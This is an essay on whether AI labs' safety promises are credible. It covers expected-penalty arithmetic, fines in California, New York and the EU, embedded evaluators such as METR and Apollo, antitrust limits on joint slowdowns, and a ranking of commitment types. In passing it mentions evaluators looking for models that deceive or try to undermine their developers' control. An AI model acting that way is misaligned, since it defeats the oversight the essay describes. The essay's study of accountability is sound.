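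The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, but both men know he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess a shameful secret, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim talked. Giving the kidnapper a way to hurt him makes the victim safer, because it makes his promise believable. Schelling saw the same logic in company law. A company benefits from the right to be sued, because few people would lend it money if no court could hold it to its word.

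Oliver Williamson applied this idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A firm can support a promise with a "hostage", something valuable, such as a deposit, that it will lose if it breaks the promise. Williamson warned that the hostage should not be too attractive to whoever holds it. If an AI lab had to pay its fines to a rival, for example, the rival would have a reason to invent breaches.

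Suppose that waiting three months for a safeguard would cost a lab $6 billion. If it releases the model without the safeguard, there is a 50% chance that someone will find out, and the lab will then lose $5 billion in fines and business. Breaking the promise costs it $2.5 billion on average, so a lab that cares only about money will break it. If the chance of detection is 90% and the penalty is $9 billion, breaking the promise costs $8.1 billion on average, and the same lab will wait. In general, the promise holds if:

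probability of detection × penalty > cost of keeping the promise

In this example, neither improvement is enough by itself. A 90% chance of losing $5 billion and a 50% chance of losing $9 billion each give an expected loss of $4.5 billion, which is less than the cost of waiting.

A sincere lab might wait even if it lost out by doing so, but outsiders can't see sincerity. A promise that passes this test is believable even from a lab they distrust. One that fails could pass if the penalty were larger, detection were more likely, or the lab lost less by waiting because its rivals were waiting too.

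### What the law can punish

The penalties in American AI safety laws are tiny compared with the cost of waiting. Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its own safety framework faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A lab certain to be caught in one violation would still save almost $6 billion by paying the fine instead of waiting, and California would have to prove 6,000 violations before the fines matched the cost of waiting.

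Lawmakers cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $5 billion of computing power to train, a second violation could have cost $1.5 billion.

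SB 53 also lets labs weaken their promises without anyone's permission, though a lab that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law's ban on false statements may be more useful. It makes hiding a breach riskier than openly weakening a framework, because large developers must not materially mislead people about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

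New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators first passed allowed fines ten times as large and banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a weaker law.

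European penalties are closer to the necessary size. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its level in the second quarter of 2026 for a year, it would total $46 billion, and the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost a lab more than the fine.

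The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the law. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to proceed with a model unless they judge its most serious risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed, so they still have something like a pause pledge in Europe, although they have loosened the pledges in their own frameworks. But signing is voluntary, Meta refused, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

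Investors could claim much larger sums. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If such a statement caused Anthropic's shares to fall 10% below the offering price, the company could owe up to about $8.1 billion, a tenth of what it raised. That is enough to make a lab careful about what it tells investors. However, a sincere promise to pause is not false just because the company later changes its mind, and courts often dismiss vague assurances as sales talk. The law also covers only shareholders' losses from a lower share price, so it would not compensate the public for harm from a dangerous model.

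### Inspectors inside the labs

A large fine won't deter a lab that expects nobody to discover the breach. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" to Anthropic so they could check whether it kept its commitments. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and similar access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

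METR's first major assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows what inspectors can add. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was accelerating its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold at which its policy would recognise a new level of danger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97. Outsiders needed access to the private version to compare it with the public one.

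METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, and Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR may not have prompted that announcement, but the timing makes it weaker evidence of what Anthropic would disclose if nobody were checking.

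METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how little of an inspector's evidence may reach the public. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where the removals mattered. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the missing evidence, Anthropic refused to provide it. The company's reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), said the details could help other developers go faster, and accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". This is a reasonable motive for secrecy in a race that Anthropic says is too fast, but readers still have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

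METR's independence therefore matters. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke its authority at any time.

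METR did not depend on Anthropic financially for the assessment. It took no payment, although it used free access to Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It was willing to question Anthropic's threshold, which is some evidence that friendship has not silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer because it would apply even to a fully independent evaluator. An evaluator that the lab can dismiss has less power than a bank supervisor, and may hesitate to publish findings that would end the arrangement.

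OpenAI has allowed less access. On 12 September, Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access". In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The terms differ between organisations, and two have described theirs in some detail.

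Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. They can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about internal models. OpenAI can request redactions, though an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

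Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) explains that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Since the project began, Apollo has said the terms fall below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

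Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman's promise is less than three months old, so it is fairer to call it unfulfilled than broken. But the limits on access matter most when a breach is concealed. An assessor who can examine only records OpenAI has selected is unlikely to find what OpenAI wants to hide, and staff who saw three colleagues dismissed in the autumn may not volunteer it.

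Goodfire's independence is also in question. It will use its tools for examining the inside of models to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but inspecting a possible buyer still creates a potential conflict of interest.

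None of these inspectors can stop a launch. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testing also needs common standards, ways to report failures and a duty to fix them. Outside certification of chemical companies carried no penalties for poor results and had no clear effect on accidents or emissions. Embedded assessors see far more than those certifiers did, but they still need someone with the power to act on what they find.

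### Why it is hard to stop alone

Even a lab that would like to wait can be better off releasing its model. Suppose two labs each have a dangerous model and must decide whether to release it now or wait for better safeguards. The table shows what each lab would gain, in billions of dollars per quarter, after allowing for the risk that a disaster would harm that lab. The figures are invented.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
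|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **Lab A releases** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both labs would do better if they both waited than if they both released. But whatever B does, A gets 2 more by releasing than by waiting, so A's unconditional promise to wait is fragile. If B releases and takes the customers, A gets 2 if it keeps its promise and 4 if it breaks it.

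Now suppose the labs face this choice every quarter, and each promises to wait for as long as the other does. A lab that breaks the agreement gains an extra 2 for one quarter. Its rival then releases too, and both get 4 instead of 8 in every later quarter. Let d be the value a lab places on a dollar next quarter compared with a dollar now. Keeping the agreement is better if the later losses outweigh the first gain:

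4d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 2, which means d ≥ 1/3

Most companies value next quarter's money at much more than a third of this quarter's, so the agreement should be stable if the rival notices a breach at once. If a breach stays hidden for three quarters, the condition becomes d³ ≥ 1/3, so d must be at least 0.69. A lab would put a low value on future money if it expected the first company with a sufficiently powerful model to win the whole market. A conditional commitment therefore depends on rivals being able to see each other's conduct quickly and expecting to keep competing.

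An agreement between labs also needs every serious competitor to take part. In his November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two American companies could fully comply with an agreement and later abandon it because of competition from a Chinese company that hadn't joined.

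Stopping alone can still be useful as a costly signal, an action that reveals a lab's real priorities because an insincere lab would not take it. Williams and Freund argue that a pause by Anthropic would have shown that it took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to act. The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is a small test of that idea. According to his essay, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks, though some news reports described the delay as a pause in releases. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by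 at least six weeks*.

If a three-month delay costs $6 billion, six weeks might cost about $3 billion, which is a lot to spend on publicity. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells and applies only to pretraining, not to all of the company's research. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started pretraining in November. METR's staff might be able to check that, and their confirmation would make the delay a more convincing signal.

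### Agreeing to slow down together

A lab that waits loses fewer customers if its rivals wait too, so it needs a smaller penalty to keep its promise. Several proposals in autumn 2026 aimed to get labs to wait together. Amodei's September essay called on companies to "pace the frontier", and his November essay set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

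On the same day as the second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A shared measure could help labs notice breaches quickly, and the two-lab game shows that an agreement depends on this. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's publication of its own perplexity figures "an excellent sign".

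Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he objected to using perplexity as the limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A lab could then stay below the agreed limit while its models became more dangerous, which is another case of the means-ends problem. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and Kaplan might prefer a different measure for that reason, but that doesn't affect whether his objections are right.

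Someone would also have to run the agreement. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay and based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. It is private, but most brokers must join it by law, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. Without similar powers, an AI body would be closer to the chemical industry's programme, which expelled no one in its early years. Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese labs test one another's models. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require labs to admit outside evaluators.

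Competition law makes private agreements between AI labs risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case because public statements are not by themselves an agreement. An actual agreement would be easier to challenge in court. If companies agree to limit what they sell, customers may pay more for worse products, even if the purpose is safety.

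A good motive may not protect the labs from American competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because firms can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement to share safety tests would be easier to defend than an agreement to delay products, since it restricts competition much less.

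Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies allowed to meet about slowing down could also discuss prices. Legislation avoids most of this difficulty, because companies may lobby together for a law that limits all of them. Such a law would also bind a competitor that refused to join.

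### A promise that Anthropic kept at a price

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War tested whether the company would keep a promise that a powerful customer wanted it to break. The department, which had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, wanted the company to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company until the end of that week to agree. He threatened to cancel the contract and to designate Anthropic a military supply chain risk, which would stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. He also said he might use a Korean War-era law to force the company to cooperate. Amodei refused, and Hegseth announced the designation.

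Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked them in March, but later rulings favored Anthropic in August and the government in September. The company therefore kept its promise for months without knowing whether a court would relieve it of the consequences. Its finance chief had told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, though a company suing for relief has a reason to give a high estimate.

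A sceptic can argue that the refusal hurt Anthropic less than it seemed to. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, and staff who had joined Anthropic for its principles might have left if it had given in. The promise was also narrow. Anthropic was willing to supply the military for many other purposes, and Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough to control them. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude in either way Anthropic had ruled out, so the company may have been defending a limit that made little practical difference.

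These points weaken the evidence but don't remove it. In the earlier example, keeping a promise raised belief in a lab's sincerity from 60% to about 93%, because 90% of sincere labs but only 10% of insincere ones would have kept it. If the sceptic is right that the publicity would have tempted 40% of insincere labs to refuse the Pentagon, belief in Anthropic's sincerity should rise only to about 77%.

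The refusal is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would pause. Anthropic took a large financial risk by refusing, and it lost business to OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department within hours. But it could keep training models as fast as before. A pause would risk its place among the leading labs, which its leaders consider essential to its mission. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published the same week as the refusal, on the day Amodei met Hegseth.

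### Ranking the promises

The table ranks seven kinds of promise from most to least credible to outsiders when labs are competing. The order is a judgement based on what a lab must give up to keep each promise, how easily outsiders can see a breach, and what the lab would lose by breaking it.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Visibility of a breach | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal duties | Usually low | Fairly high, if officials look | Set by others, but often small |
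| 2. Regular disclosure | Low | High if a report is missing, low if it is misleading | Embarrassment, and sometimes legal liability |
| 3. Safeguards already in place | Moderate | High for public filters, low for internal security | Lost customers, and possible fines |
| 4. Protection for staff who speak out | Low until someone does | High for contracts, low for quiet retaliation | Lawsuits and resignations |
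| 5. Governance structures | Low until they block a decision | High for formal rules, low for real influence | Little, if insiders can change the rules |
| 6. Spending pledges | High when chips are scarce | Low without published accounts | Almost none |
| 7. Pauses | Very high | High for releases, low for training | Small compared with the cost |

Legal duties rank first because a lab can't cancel them by rewriting a policy. SB 53 mostly requires labs to follow rules they wrote themselves, and a $1 million fine is too small to make a lab hold back a profitable model. But publishing a framework or reporting an incident is such a small burden that even a modest fine, along with the embarrassment of a court case, should usually be enough to make labs comply.

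Regular disclosure requires few resources, and anyone can notice when a report fails to appear. But a lab can publish on time and still leave out what matters, as the two versions of Anthropic's August report suggest. Disclosure would rank lower among these commitments if no outsider could compare the public version of a report with the private one.

A lab that promises to keep running an existing safeguard has already paid to build it, and customers and researchers can test whether its public filters still work. But a lab can switch off internal monitoring without anyone outside noticing, and attackers may learn to defeat a safeguard even if the lab maintains it. The promise is most credible for safeguards that outsiders can test by attacking them.

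A promise to protect staff who speak out is extremely valuable when a lab keeps it, because employees can reveal breaches of every other promise. But it isn't easy to believe, so it doesn't belong at the top. SB 53 does give it some legal force. Once a covered employee shows that speaking out contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. However, the law covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and a lab can often find another reason to let someone go.

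OpenAI's history is the best argument for ranking governance structures higher. In November 2023, its non-profit board dismissed Altman, which showed that a board's formal powers could be used against the most powerful person in the company. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal authority to remove him but lacked the support to make its decision last. Anthropic's trust has never faced a comparable test.

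Spending pledges rank low mainly because of how labs have written them. OpenAI, for example, pledged 20% of computing power but published no accounts. A pledge of a stated share each quarter, with an auditor to confirm it, could rise to third place.

Pauses are the commitment least likely to survive competition, although labs did hold back in 2026. OpenAI stopped some training in August, and Anthropic restricted Mythos and later delayed its next model. This is good reason to think that labs will sometimes stop, but their leaders did so when they judged it right and could decide differently next time. A promise made in advance has to hold even when the leaders would rather continue, and no current penalty for breaking it comes close to what a lab could lose in a long pause.
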